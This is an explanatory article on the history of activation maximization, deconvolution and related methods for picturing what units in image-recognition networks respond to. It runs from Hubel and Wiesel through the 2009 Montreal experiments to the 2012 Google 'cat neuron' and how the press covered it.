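# Activation maximization and deconvolution: how vision researchers pictured neural network features before feature visualization

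## What a unit in a vision network computes, and ways to picture it

Activation maximization and deconvolution are methods for picturing what single units in an image-recognition network respond to. A unit, or neuron, is a number that the network computes on the way from an image to an answer, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image. Activation maximization changes an image step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation, without changing the network. Deconvolution starts from a photograph and works backwards from one activation to the pixels that produced it. University groups in Montreal, New York, Oxford, Wyoming and Freiburg, and at Cornell, developed these methods between 2009 and 2017, some with industry partners. Google researchers then made "feature visualization" the usual name for images made by activation maximization, and a team at OpenAI used such images to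 study how units work together.

Researchers wanted pictures because nobody decides in advance what a unit will detect. Training automatically sets the numbers inside the network, leaving engineers with a system that works and only a vague idea why. Hadji and Wildes complained in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) that much of computer vision still treated these networks as black boxes.

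### Layers, filters and channels

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function $F$ to the total. Hadji and Wildes write this as $h_j = F(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} x_i)$, where $h_j$ is the unit's activation, the $x_i$ are its inputs, the $w_{ij}$ are its weights and $b_j$ is its bias. Without $F$, each unit would compute only a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

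Convolutional networks, the usual design for images in this period, need fewer weights because each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch. Sliding the filter across the image (convolution) gives one activation per position, and these activations form a grid called a channel, or feature map.

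A toy example has an image of nine pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a filter of four weights:

```
image        filter
0 1 0        -1 1
0 1 0        -1 1
1 1 1
```

The filter fits into the image at four positions. At the top left it covers a black column beside a white one, and with a bias of zero the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. The top right gives −2, the bottom left 1 and the bottom right −1. So the filter detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right. The layer then applies the nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear function (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The four results become 2, 0, 1 and 0. Many layers finish with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, here 2. If the vertical white bar were one column further to the right, the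 pooled value would still be 2. Pooling therefore makes the output somewhat less sensitive to the edge's position, but it also discards information about where the edge was.

Real networks differ mainly in scale. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer, which gives 96 channels. Four more convolutional layers follow. Because each layer combines patches of the one below, a unit's receptive field (the part of the image that can affect it) grows with depth. In the top layers, every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. The last layer has one unit per class, such as "lawn mower". The raw value of that unit is the class score, which a final step turns into a probability.

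Training sets the weights. In supervised training, every image has a label, and the procedure makes small adjustments to the weights over many passes through the data to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the labels. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the dataset used in most of the work in this field. Unsupervised training uses no labels. For example, an autoencoder turns an image into a code and reconstructs the image from that code, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original.

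Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that after supervised training, one knows which output unit to picture for each class. After unsupervised training, one has to search for a unit that happens to respond to, say, faces, and that search requires labelled images. Units in the middle layers have no labels under either kind of training.

### Why only the first layer is easy to draw

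A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour it covers, so it can be printed as a small picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, write that such pictures usually showed pen-stroke detectors in networks trained on handwritten digits and edge detectors in networks trained on patches of natural images.

Pictures of first-layer weights are informative because they also show the pattern each unit responds to most strongly. Before the nonlinear function, a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels. Among all inputs of the same overall strength, the one that makes this sum largest is proportional to the filter. For the toy filter, that input is a patch with a dark left half and a bright right half, which is what the filter looks like when printed.

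Second-layer filters can't be displayed directly as images. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, each one has weights for 96 channels, while an image has only three colour channels. Those weights also act on values that have already passed through ReLU and pooling, so no fixed arrangement of pixels corresponds to them. Zeiler and Fergus remark that, for this reason, researchers had mostly visualized only the first layer.

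### The gradient with respect to the image

For any unit at any depth, we can still measure how its activation would change if the image changed a little. The top-left unit of the toy example, for instance, has an activation of 2. Brightening either of its two right-hand pixels by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.1, brightening either left-hand pixel lowers it by 0.1, and brightening any of the other five pixels has no effect. These nine sensitivities (1, −1 or 0) are the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. They have the same layout as the input, so they can be displayed as an image.

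The gradient also shows how to change the image to raise the activation. If every pixel changes by 0.1 times its sensitivity, the left-hand pixels fall to −0.1, the right-hand ones rise to 1.1, and the activation goes from 2 to 2.4. Another such step gives 2.8, and further steps would keep raising it indefinitely, so practical methods need some limit on the image. For the top-right unit, however, the method has no direction to follow from this image, because the unit's sum was −2, ReLU made that 0, and the gradient is zero for every pixel.

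The top-left unit's sensitivities are its weights, which stay the same for every image that keeps the unit above zero. For a unit deep in the network, the sensitivities depend on the image. Simonyan and colleagues explain that near a given photograph, a class score is roughly a weighted sum of pixels, with the gradient at that photograph supplying the weights.

Researchers can compute all this with backpropagation, the method already used in training, which efficiently passes sensitivities backwards through the layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error while the images stay fixed. To picture a unit, researchers instead adjust the image and leave the weights unchanged.

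### Three ways to ask what a unit detects

A unit that activates strongly for a photograph of a lawn mower on grass may detect the mower, the grass, or the combination. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* to argue for synthesized images, but it is a fair test of the other methods too.

The simplest approach is to run a large collection of real images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the images with the highest activations. These top-activating images are useful because they are real and the unit did respond to them. If they include mowers on gravel and mowers in a shop, the unit can respond without grass. If they include cows in meadows and football pitches, the unit is more likely responding to grass. But people tend to photograph lawn mowers on lawns, and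 if every top image shows a mower on a lawn, the images can't show which of the two the unit responds to.

Erhan and colleagues had already listed the difficulties in 2009: how many images to keep, how to work out what they have in common, and how to tell which part of each one drives the unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, add that the collection may not contain the image that would settle what a unit responds to, and that the usual top nine may show only one of several things it responds to. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 paper cites an example from neuroscience of a cell with several such triggers: a neuron in a human brain that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her in costume and her printed name. Nine photographs of her face would not have shown that the neuron also responded to her name.

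Researchers still study units by collecting the pictures that activate them most. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) ran 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through a computer model of visual neurons in monkeys and kept both the most and the least activating ones. All the pictures were first brought to equal strength within each neuron's receptive field, so that none could rank highest through high contrast alone. Language models now do some of the work of finding what the pictures have in common. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model describes in one sentence what a unit detects, such as green vegetation, including leaves and grass. It then uses that sentence and captions of new image patches to predict how strongly the unit will respond. This improves on judging the pictures by eye, since a wrong description should predict badly, but it cannot separate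 two things that always occur together in the patches.

Projecting a unit's activity back onto a photograph addresses the narrower problem of finding which part of the picture matters. The deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus's procedure for running the network's operations in reverse, produces an image of the structures that excited the unit. Applied to the mower photograph, it might show blades of grass and leave the mower blank. Zeiler and Fergus report a similar case, in which the top nine patches for a fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common until the projections picked out the grass in the background. But a projection can only show what its photograph contains, and if both mower and grass appear in it, we can't tell whether either alone would have excited the unit.

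Synthesis starts from noise or a blank image instead of a photograph. The computer follows the gradient to change the image until the unit's activation is high, and people then look at the result. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesized an image for the "lawn mower" output unit, grass appeared in it. Since the starting image contained no grass, they had some reason to think that the network had learned to use the lawn as a clue. But the image shows only that grass raises the activation, and the unit might respond nearly as well to a mower on a bare floor.

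With no restriction on the image, the procedure tends to produce patterns that excite the unit but look like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add a prior, meaning any penalty, filter or restriction that pushes the result toward natural-looking images. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues concede that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a feature in the picture comes from the unit or from the prior. For example, an image generator trained on photographs with many lawns could add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to grass, and the result would look just as convincing.

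### Precursors before 2009

The idea of looking for the input that a unit prefers comes from the physiology of vision. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the cat's brain while presenting patterns of light, and found cells that responded to bars or edges at particular angles. They reasoned about stages of the visual pathway much as later researchers reasoned about layers. The pattern that works best at one stage may not work best at the next, and the differences may reveal what each stage contributes. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) describe searching by hand for the "optimum stimulus", showing the animal stationary and moving shapes as the electrode advanced and using the background activity of nearby cells as a guide.

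Researchers began following gradients to find inputs soon after backpropagation became popular. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, observed that any two of a network's input, weights and output can be used to solve for the third. Training solves for the weights. Williams instead fixed the weights and solved for the input, using a small network that mapped letters to speech sounds. The network had learned seven words, among them "was" and "won", and Williams ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. Given the first two sounds, which "was" and "won" share, it settled on "wos", which was not one of the seven words. The final consonant then determined the vowel. Williams also noted that such problems generally have many solutions, so one may have to accept the solution nearest the starting point.

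Linden and Kindermann (1989) independently proposed the same technique in *Inversion of multilayer nets* as a tool for examining networks, including feature detection, and warned that the result depends on where the search begins. Linden (1992) later posted a short history to an internet newsgroup, *Re: Network Inversion*, in which he named Williams's paper as the earliest he had found and mentioned experiments he and Kindermann had done on handwritten digits. He recalled that Williams had used the full database of NETtalk, a well-known text-to-speech network, but the original paper includes only the seven words. Both Williams's version and Linden and Kindermann's aimed for a chosen output pattern, whereas activation maximization raises one unit's activation as high as possible.

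Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, came closest to the later method. Their units were quadratic functions of the image, $g(x) = \frac{1}{2}x^T H x + f^T x + c$, where $f$ holds a weight for each pixel and $H$ a weight for each pair of pixels. $f$ can be drawn directly, like a first-layer filter. To picture the whole function, they borrowed the physiologists' approach and computed the optimal stimulus, the input $x^+$ with the largest $g(x)$ among all inputs of a fixed norm $r$ (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values). The optimum looks like $f$ when $r$ is very small and depends mainly on $H$ when $r$ is very large, so they usually set $r$ to the average norm of the real inputs. For units trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes, nearly every optimum was a small striped patch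 that faded toward its edges, in agreement with recordings from the visual cortex.

Besides the image that excites each unit most, they computed the one that suppresses it most. They also made short films that start at the optimal image and change it in the directions that reduce the response most slowly, stopping when the response drops below 80 percent of its maximum. In some films the stripes slid sideways, and in others they turned or changed size, which gave an idea of the variations a unit tolerates.

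Berkes and Wiskott warned that a unit's optimal stimulus may lie in a region where real images seldom fall. In that case, the stimulus is an artificial input that drives the unit into an unusual state, and more ordinary images account for most of what the unit does. They wrote that one symptom would be a response to the optimal stimulus far outside the unit's normal range.

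## Montreal, 2009: activation maximization on deep belief networks

Activation maximization got its name in June 2009, when Erhan and colleagues described the method in Technical Report 1341 of the Université de Montréal's computer science department. Three years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had found a way to train networks with many layers by training the layers one at a time without labels, then adjusting the whole network with labels. Several groups were building such networks in different ways and comparing them by error rates and pictures of the first-layer filters. The Montreal group wanted to see what the higher layers had learned, using a method that would work on almost any network.

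### The two networks

The group tested the method on a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder, each with three layers above the pixels. In both networks, every unit received input from the whole layer below, unlike units in a convolutional layer.

A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a visible layer and a hidden layer, and in the basic version every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Weights connect the two layers, but there are none within a layer. Given the visible values $x_j$, hidden unit $i$ turns on with probability

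$$P(h_i = 1 \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(c_i + \sum_j W_{ij} x_j\Big),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units, $c_i$ is the hidden unit's bias, and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same weights work in the other direction: given the hidden values, visible unit $j$ turns on with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(b_j + \sum_i W_{ij} h_i)$, where $b_j$ is its own bias. A trained machine can therefore generate images as well as respond to them.

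To build the stack, researchers train the first machine on images, freeze its weights, and train the second machine on the hidden values the first produces. The third machine learns from the second in the same way. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) explains that the finished weights also define an ordinary network, in which each unit passes on its probability of being 1 instead of a random 0 or 1. This version has the gradients that activation maximization needs.

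The layers of a stacked denoising autoencoder also learn one at a time. Each layer receives a damaged copy of its input, and training adjusts the weights so that the undamaged input can be reconstructed from the layer's output. Without the damage, a layer with more units than inputs could reconstruct its input perfectly by copying it. The Montreal experiments used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random subset of pixels black or white. The units compute the same sigmoid of a weighted sum as those in the deep belief network, but this autoencoder has no built-in procedure for generating new images.

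### Maximizing at a fixed norm

For unit $i$ in layer $j$, the method looks for

$$x^* = \underset{\|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the network's fixed weights and biases, and $h_{ij}$ is the unit's activation. The norm $\|x\|$ must equal a chosen value $\rho$. Erhan and colleagues set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the dataset, as Berkes and Wiskott had done for quadratic units. They defined the activation as the weighted sum plus bias, before the sigmoid. The same image maximizes this sum and the sigmoid's output, because the sigmoid always rises with the sum, but the sigmoid is almost flat when its output is near 0 or 1 and would leave hardly any gradient to follow.

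We can solve the first-layer case by hand. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights $w = (3, 4)$ and zero bias, and we fix the image's norm at $\rho = 1$. The activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, so the image $(1, 0)$ gives 3 and $(0, 1)$ gives 4. This sum equals $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. Since $\|w\| = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and $\|x\| = 1$, the activation is $5\cos\alpha$, which is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$. That gives $x = w/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with activation $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. So the best image is the filter itself, scaled to the permitted norm. With $\rho = 2$ it would be $(1.2, 1.6)$, the same pattern at twice the strength.

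For deeper units no such formula exists, and the computer has to search:

1. Start from an image in which every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm is $\rho$ again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly increases any more.

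For the two-input unit, a first step from $(1, 0)$ of 0.1 times the gradient gives $(1.3, 0.4)$, which rescales to about $(0.96, 0.29)$. The activation rises from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56 and 4.80 over the next two steps, and approaches 5 as the image turns toward $(0.6, 0.8)$. In a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the activation may have several peaks, so the result can depend on the starting image. If different starts led to different images, Erhan and colleagues proposed averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

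Erhan and his colleagues allowed pixel values outside the range found in real images. Restricting the digit images to values between 0 and 1 made the results worse, and they argued that a picture meant to work like a filter needn't be a valid input. The drawback, which Berkes and Wiskott had warned about, is that a unit's response to such a picture may tell us little about its response to ordinary images.

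Le and colleagues later used the method on a deep autoencoder, as Simonyan and colleagues note. That work became known for its "cat neuron". Researchers still use the formula, though often with other restrictions in place of the fixed norm. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to a vision transformer, a network in which every patch of the image can influence every other from the first layer on. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) applies it to features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. There $x$ is a short text, which can't change by small amounts, so the program swaps and inserts words or pieces of words.

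### Sampling with one unit clamped

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two other methods. The first, also new, uses the deep belief network's ability to generate images. It holds the chosen unit at 1 ("clamps" it) and leaves the others free, then alternates between sampling the layer below given the unit's layer and sampling the unit's layer given the layer below. Every 100 rounds, it passes the current values down to the pixels to produce a sample image. These images show what the network generates when the unit is on, and their average gives a single picture of the unit.

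This method has almost no settings to choose, but the sampling can get stuck on one kind of image. It also doesn't work on autoencoders, or on a deep belief network that has since been trained with labels.

The samples come from $p(x \mid h_{ij} = 1)$, the distribution of images given that the unit is on. Activation maximization looks, approximately, for the image with the highest $p(h_{ij} = 1 \mid x)$, the probability that the unit is on given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

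$$p(h_{ij} = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h_{ij} = 1)\; p(h_{ij} = 1)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose the network generates only one image, $x^+$, when the unit is on. Then the right-hand side is zero for every other image, so $x^+$ is both the average sample and the image that maximizes the activation. Erhan and colleagues add that the methods should still give very similar results if the clamped samples cluster closely enough around $x^+$ relative to $p(x)$, the distribution of images the network generates with nothing clamped.

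Sampling with a unit clamped on and maximizing its activation can favor different images. In a made-up example, a unit is on 10 percent of the time, and when it is on, the network generates image A with probability 0.9 and image B with probability 0.1. With nothing clamped, the probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.02 for B. The probability that the unit is on is then 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18 given A, and 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 0.5 given B. Sampling would mostly produce A, even though A often appears when the unit is off. Maximization would select B, which is rarer but a much better sign that the unit is on.

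In the experiments, the samples looked like training examples, while the maximized images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe a unit more accurately, because all the other units also affect how a sample looks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) prefer sampling in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They draw images from a model of natural images, favouring those that activate a feature, because they argue that maximization moves towards a single peak that may be far from any natural image.

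### Adding up the filters below

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had published the other method in 2008. They pictured each second-layer unit by adding up first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight to that unit, and found corner detectors. For example, if a unit has large weights to a horizontal edge filter and a vertical one that meet at one end, their sum looks like a corner.

The method is fast, but the researcher has to choose how many filters to include. A picture made from only a few of the strongest filters leaves out most of what the unit receives. Erhan and colleagues settled on 100 by eye. The sum also leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers.

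Activation maximization takes the first layer's sigmoid into account. For a second-layer unit, the gradient is also a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but each filter's weight is multiplied by $s_k(1 - s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the output of first-layer unit $k$ for the current image. This factor is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, and less than 0.01 when the output is above 0.99. If all first-layer outputs are near 0.5, the gradient is about a quarter of the plain weighted sum, so the two methods point in the same direction. If the image drives some outputs close to 0 or 1, those units' filters contribute almost nothing to the gradient but keep their full weight in the plain sum.

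### Digits, patches and nine random starts

The group used 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Loosli and colleagues had made these images by randomly stretching and bending the digits of MNIST, a standard dataset. The group also used 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

On the digits, some of the third-layer images looked like pseudo-digits. On the natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief network produced gratings (parallel stripes), and the second and third layers of the autoencoder included corner detectors. The first-layer filters of the deep belief network trained on patches didn't look like the clean edge detectors that the autoencoder had learned, and Erhan and colleagues wrote that they might have dismissed the network as a bad model of natural images for that reason. But after seeing the edges and gratings in the second-layer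 pictures, they concluded that it was learning "something quite interesting".

The group ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were also close, although the report doesn't list them. This surprised the group because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or each unit's activation had one dominant peak, at least in networks trained on these images. They called this their main experimental finding. It matters because a single picture is a reasonable description of a unit whose activation has only one peak.

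However, the nine random starting images were fairly similar. Pixels drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1 average 0.5, so each image was mid-grey with noise on top. Treated as vectors, two such images are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in a space of 144 or 784 pixels would be close to 90 degrees apart. All nine searches may have reached the same maximum because their starting points were so similar.

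Nguyen and colleagues report in their 2019 survey that different random starts also often converge to similar images in networks trained on photographs. Yet a single unit in those networks can respond to quite different things. One, for example, responded to both human faces and lion faces. So similar images from different starts don't show that a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

### Whether other units respond to the same image

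An image that strongly excites a unit describes it poorly if it also excites most of the layer, so Erhan and colleagues gave each unit's image to the network and recorded how the other units responded. They displayed the outputs as a grid with one row per image and one column per unit. The values were high along the diagonal, which showed each unit's response to its own image, so they concluded that the patterns were mostly specific to particular units.

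Before drawing the grid, they rescaled the values so that units that respond to very many patterns wouldn't dominate it. We can still compare one unit's responses to different images, but it's harder to tell whether an image excites another unit more than the one it was made for.

In larger networks, an image that maximizes one unit can also strongly excite others. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" output of an ImageNet classifier is likely to strongly excite the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike. The target unit may not even have the highest activation in its layer. They suggest maximizing the unit's probability instead of its raw score, which also favors images that lower the other scores.

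Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, made a similar table for a model that predicts activity in the human visual cortex. To make each image selective, they subtracted the average activity in the rest of the cortex from the quantity they maximized, but two of their seven images still excited a neighbouring region more than the intended one.

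### Choosing between the pictures

On the second layer of the deep belief network trained on digits, the three methods produced related but different pictures. The average of the clamped samples nearly always looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. The weighted sums of filters seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximization found, and the maximized images were sharper. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximization because its results looked more interesting. But they acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods, so the experiment could not show whether the sharper images were more or less accurate. Later papers addressed this problem in different ways.

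Erhan and colleagues still used the pictures as evidence about training in their 2010 paper. They compared pictures of the same units of a deep belief network before and after 7.5 million training updates with labels. The patterns stayed recognizable, changing least in the first layer and more in the third. A network trained only with labels gave very different pictures, and those from its second and third layers were harder to interpret. The researchers saw this as consistent with their hypothesis that the initial unsupervised training confines a network to a region of possible weights that later training doesn't leave. But they conceded that one image "does not do justice" to a nonlinear feature, because it leaves out the other patterns that activate the unit.

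Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* addresses the same problem by extending Berkes and Wiskott's method to any network. The method makes films of the variations a unit tolerates. For most units of a trained network, the films again showed a striped patch shifting, rotating or changing size. Some units with random weights also had preferred inputs that looked like gratings, though their films were often messy, so a tidy preferred input is weak evidence that a unit has learned anything.

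### The failure at 20 by 20 pixels

When Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single best image. Sampling also got worse, because the clamped samples fell into many different groups and their average was no longer meaningful.

They suspected that the methods had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are simple. Their results support this explanation over one based on size alone. A digit image has 784 pixels, almost twice the 400 in a 20-by-20 patch, yet the search had settled on one pattern for the digits. Every digit image shows a few strokes on a plain background, while a 20-by-20 patch of a natural scene can contain several edges, corners and textures in many arrangements. If a unit responds to more than one arrangement, each can produce its own peak.

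Full-size photographs are far more varied. An object can appear at any position, from any side and against any background, and a unit that detects it has to respond to many of these versions. The colour photographs that Zeiler and Fergus later used have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, compared with 400 in the patches that had already caused trouble. Erhan and colleagues wrote that it was "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew, but they thought convolutional networks would probably still allow good visualizations.

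Fixing the norm doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only the overall strength of the image and allows any arrangement of pixels. Random speckle and a photograph of a dog can have the same norm. Nguyen and colleagues started from full-size noise and maximized the "bell pepper" output of a network trained on ImageNet, with no restriction on the image. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to people it looked like fine-grained noise. A fixed norm would have limited the contrast of that noise without making it look more like a pepper.

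## Google and Stanford, 2012: the cat neuron

The Montreal group's search no longer settled on a single image when the images were 20 by 20 pixels. Three years later, a team from Google and Stanford ran nearly the same search on a network that took colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, and it produced recognizable images of a human face and a cat's face. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network can learn to detect something as specific as a face when nobody marks which images contain one. The idea came from neuroscientists' conjecture that the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one category of thing, or even to one person. The team argued that if units could become that selective without labels, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

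### A billion weights and no labels

The training images were 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder with nine layers, in three identical stages of filtering, pooling and normalization. Each filtering unit in the first stage computed a weighted sum over a patch of 18 by 18 pixels. Unlike in a convolutional network, every position had its own weights. This is one reason the network had a billion weights, when other large networks of the time had around 10 million.

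A pooling unit takes the square root of the summed squares of its inputs, so inputs of 3 and 4 give 5, as do −3 and 4. The normalization layer then subtracts the local average and divides by the local strength, so faint and strong versions of a pattern give similar values.

For each stage, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i} \Big( \|W_2 W_1^T x^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^T x^{(i)})^2} \Big).$$

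Here $x^{(i)}$ is the stage's input for the $i$-th image, $W_1$ holds the filters, $W_2$ holds the weights that reconstruct the input from the filters' outputs, $H_j$ specifies which filters feed pooling unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, the second penalizes activity in the pooling units, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.1, balances the two.

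The square root in the second term also affects which filters share a pooling unit. Suppose two filters respond to the same image with values of 3 and 4. If they feed the same pooling unit, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 (ignoring $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$), but if they feed separate ones, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore tends to group filters that are active together, so the pooling unit responds to any of several related patterns. Le and colleagues hoped that three such stages would give units that respond to a face in many positions and sizes.

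A single copy of the network ran on 169 machines. The team trained five copies in parallel on different portions of the data, and the copies exchanged updates during training. This took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

### Searching for the units

To find a unit that detects faces, the team assembled 37,000 labelled test images: 13,026 faces and the rest random pictures from ImageNet. For every unit, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images, set 20 equally spaced thresholds in between, and checked how often the rule "above the threshold means a face" was right. They scored each unit by its accuracy at its best threshold and chose the highest-scoring unit as the face neuron.

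They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces among 18,409 other images, and with 13,026 human bodies among 23,974 backgrounds. In all three sets, about 35 percent of the images show the target, so always answering "no" would be correct 64.8 percent of the time.

The paper's text has 74.8 percent for cats and 76.7 percent for bodies, but one of its tables has 74.6 and 76.8. In the table below, the last row uses the figures from the text, and the baselines use those from the paper's table.

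| Accuracy (percent) | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit of the untrained network | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit of the trained network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

For cats, always answering "no" gives 10,000 mistakes on the 28,409 test images. The cat unit makes about 7,160, or 28 percent fewer. The face unit cuts the mistakes by 48 percent. These are real improvements, but the cat unit is still wrong about one test image in four, which is poor for a cat detector by ordinary standards.

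The accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed cats from false alarms, and the unit presumably made both kinds of mistake. If all 7,160 mistakes were missed cats, the unit would respond to none of the other images but find only 28 percent of the cats. If they were all false alarms, it would find every cat but also respond to 39 percent of the other images.

Choosing the unit and the threshold on the same images used to measure accuracy inflates the reported result. The effect is probably small, because the same search over just as many units in the untrained network found a best cat unit with only 66.0 percent accuracy.

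There is also good evidence that the face unit depends on faces in the training data. The team removed every training frame in which standard software detected a face, then retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy on the face test fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below the accuracy of the best image patch. The team did not report a similar control for cats.

A bigger weakness for cats is that the random ImageNet pictures used for comparison include few things that look much like a cat's face. A unit that responds to any round, furry face with two dark eyes could therefore do as well on this test as one that responds only to cats. The cat pictures also came from a separate collection, and if they were framed differently from the ImageNet ones, the framing alone could have helped the unit tell them apart.

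### What the two pictures added

Le and colleagues used two kinds of picture to check that the input that most activated each unit was a face, a cat or a body. The first was the set of test images with the highest activations, 48 of them for the face unit. The second was an image made by activation maximization with its norm fixed at 1. They noted that the top images may reflect noise and that the optimized image may be only a local maximum, so each method could partly make up for the other's weakness.

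The 48 top images add some information about the high end of the unit's range. Accuracy is measured at a threshold somewhere in the middle, so a unit could reach 81.7 percent while responding most strongly to clocks. The top images rule that out for the test set, but they make up less than half a percent of its faces and provide no information about the faces that left the unit inactive.

The optimized image is more independent evidence, because the search uses no test images. The researchers used labelled cat photographs to choose the unit, but the search followed only the gradient of the unit's activation and still produced a cat's face. A unit that had only learned a difference in framing between two image collections would probably not produce that result. However, the image doesn't show how the unit responds to dogs or foxes, and the paper prints only one optimized image per unit, whereas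 Erhan and colleagues had compared results from nine starting points.

Neither picture shows how reliable the unit is. A unit with an accuracy of 74.8 percent can still yield a clear image of a cat, and readers who saw the image without the number could easily think the unit was much more accurate.

### "It basically invented the concept of a cat"

Many readers saw the image first. It appeared in *The New York Times* with Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012), which reported that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats". Jeff Dean, a Google researcher, told the newspaper, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." The BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* reported that after three days the network could spot a cat, although nobody had told it what one looked like.

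Training used no labels, and the network had no output for "cat". The researchers used 10,000 photographs that they knew to show cats to find the cat unit among the network's many units and to set its threshold. In a 2012 radio interview, WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats*, Andrew Ng, who led the work with Dean, said the team had guessed that cats would be common on YouTube and then "looked around" for a unit that detected them. He added that cats were just one thing they happened to look for.

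The researchers made the cat image after training, by running activation maximization on the unit they had selected. Markoff wrote instead that the "Google brain" had assembled a dreamlike image of a cat. The 16,000 computers in the headline were processor cores in 1,000 machines.

Some of the exaggeration began with the researchers. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, wrote on Google's blog that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like, qualifying the claim only with quotation marks. They also credited unlabelled data for a 70 percent relative improvement on ImageNet. For that test, the team had added classifiers to the network and trained it further with labels. Accuracy over 22,000 categories rose from a previous best of 9.3 percent to 15.8 percent. But in a control reported in the paper, the same network started from random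 weights, learned only from labelled images, and reached 13.6 percent. So about two thirds of the gain didn't need the unlabelled images.

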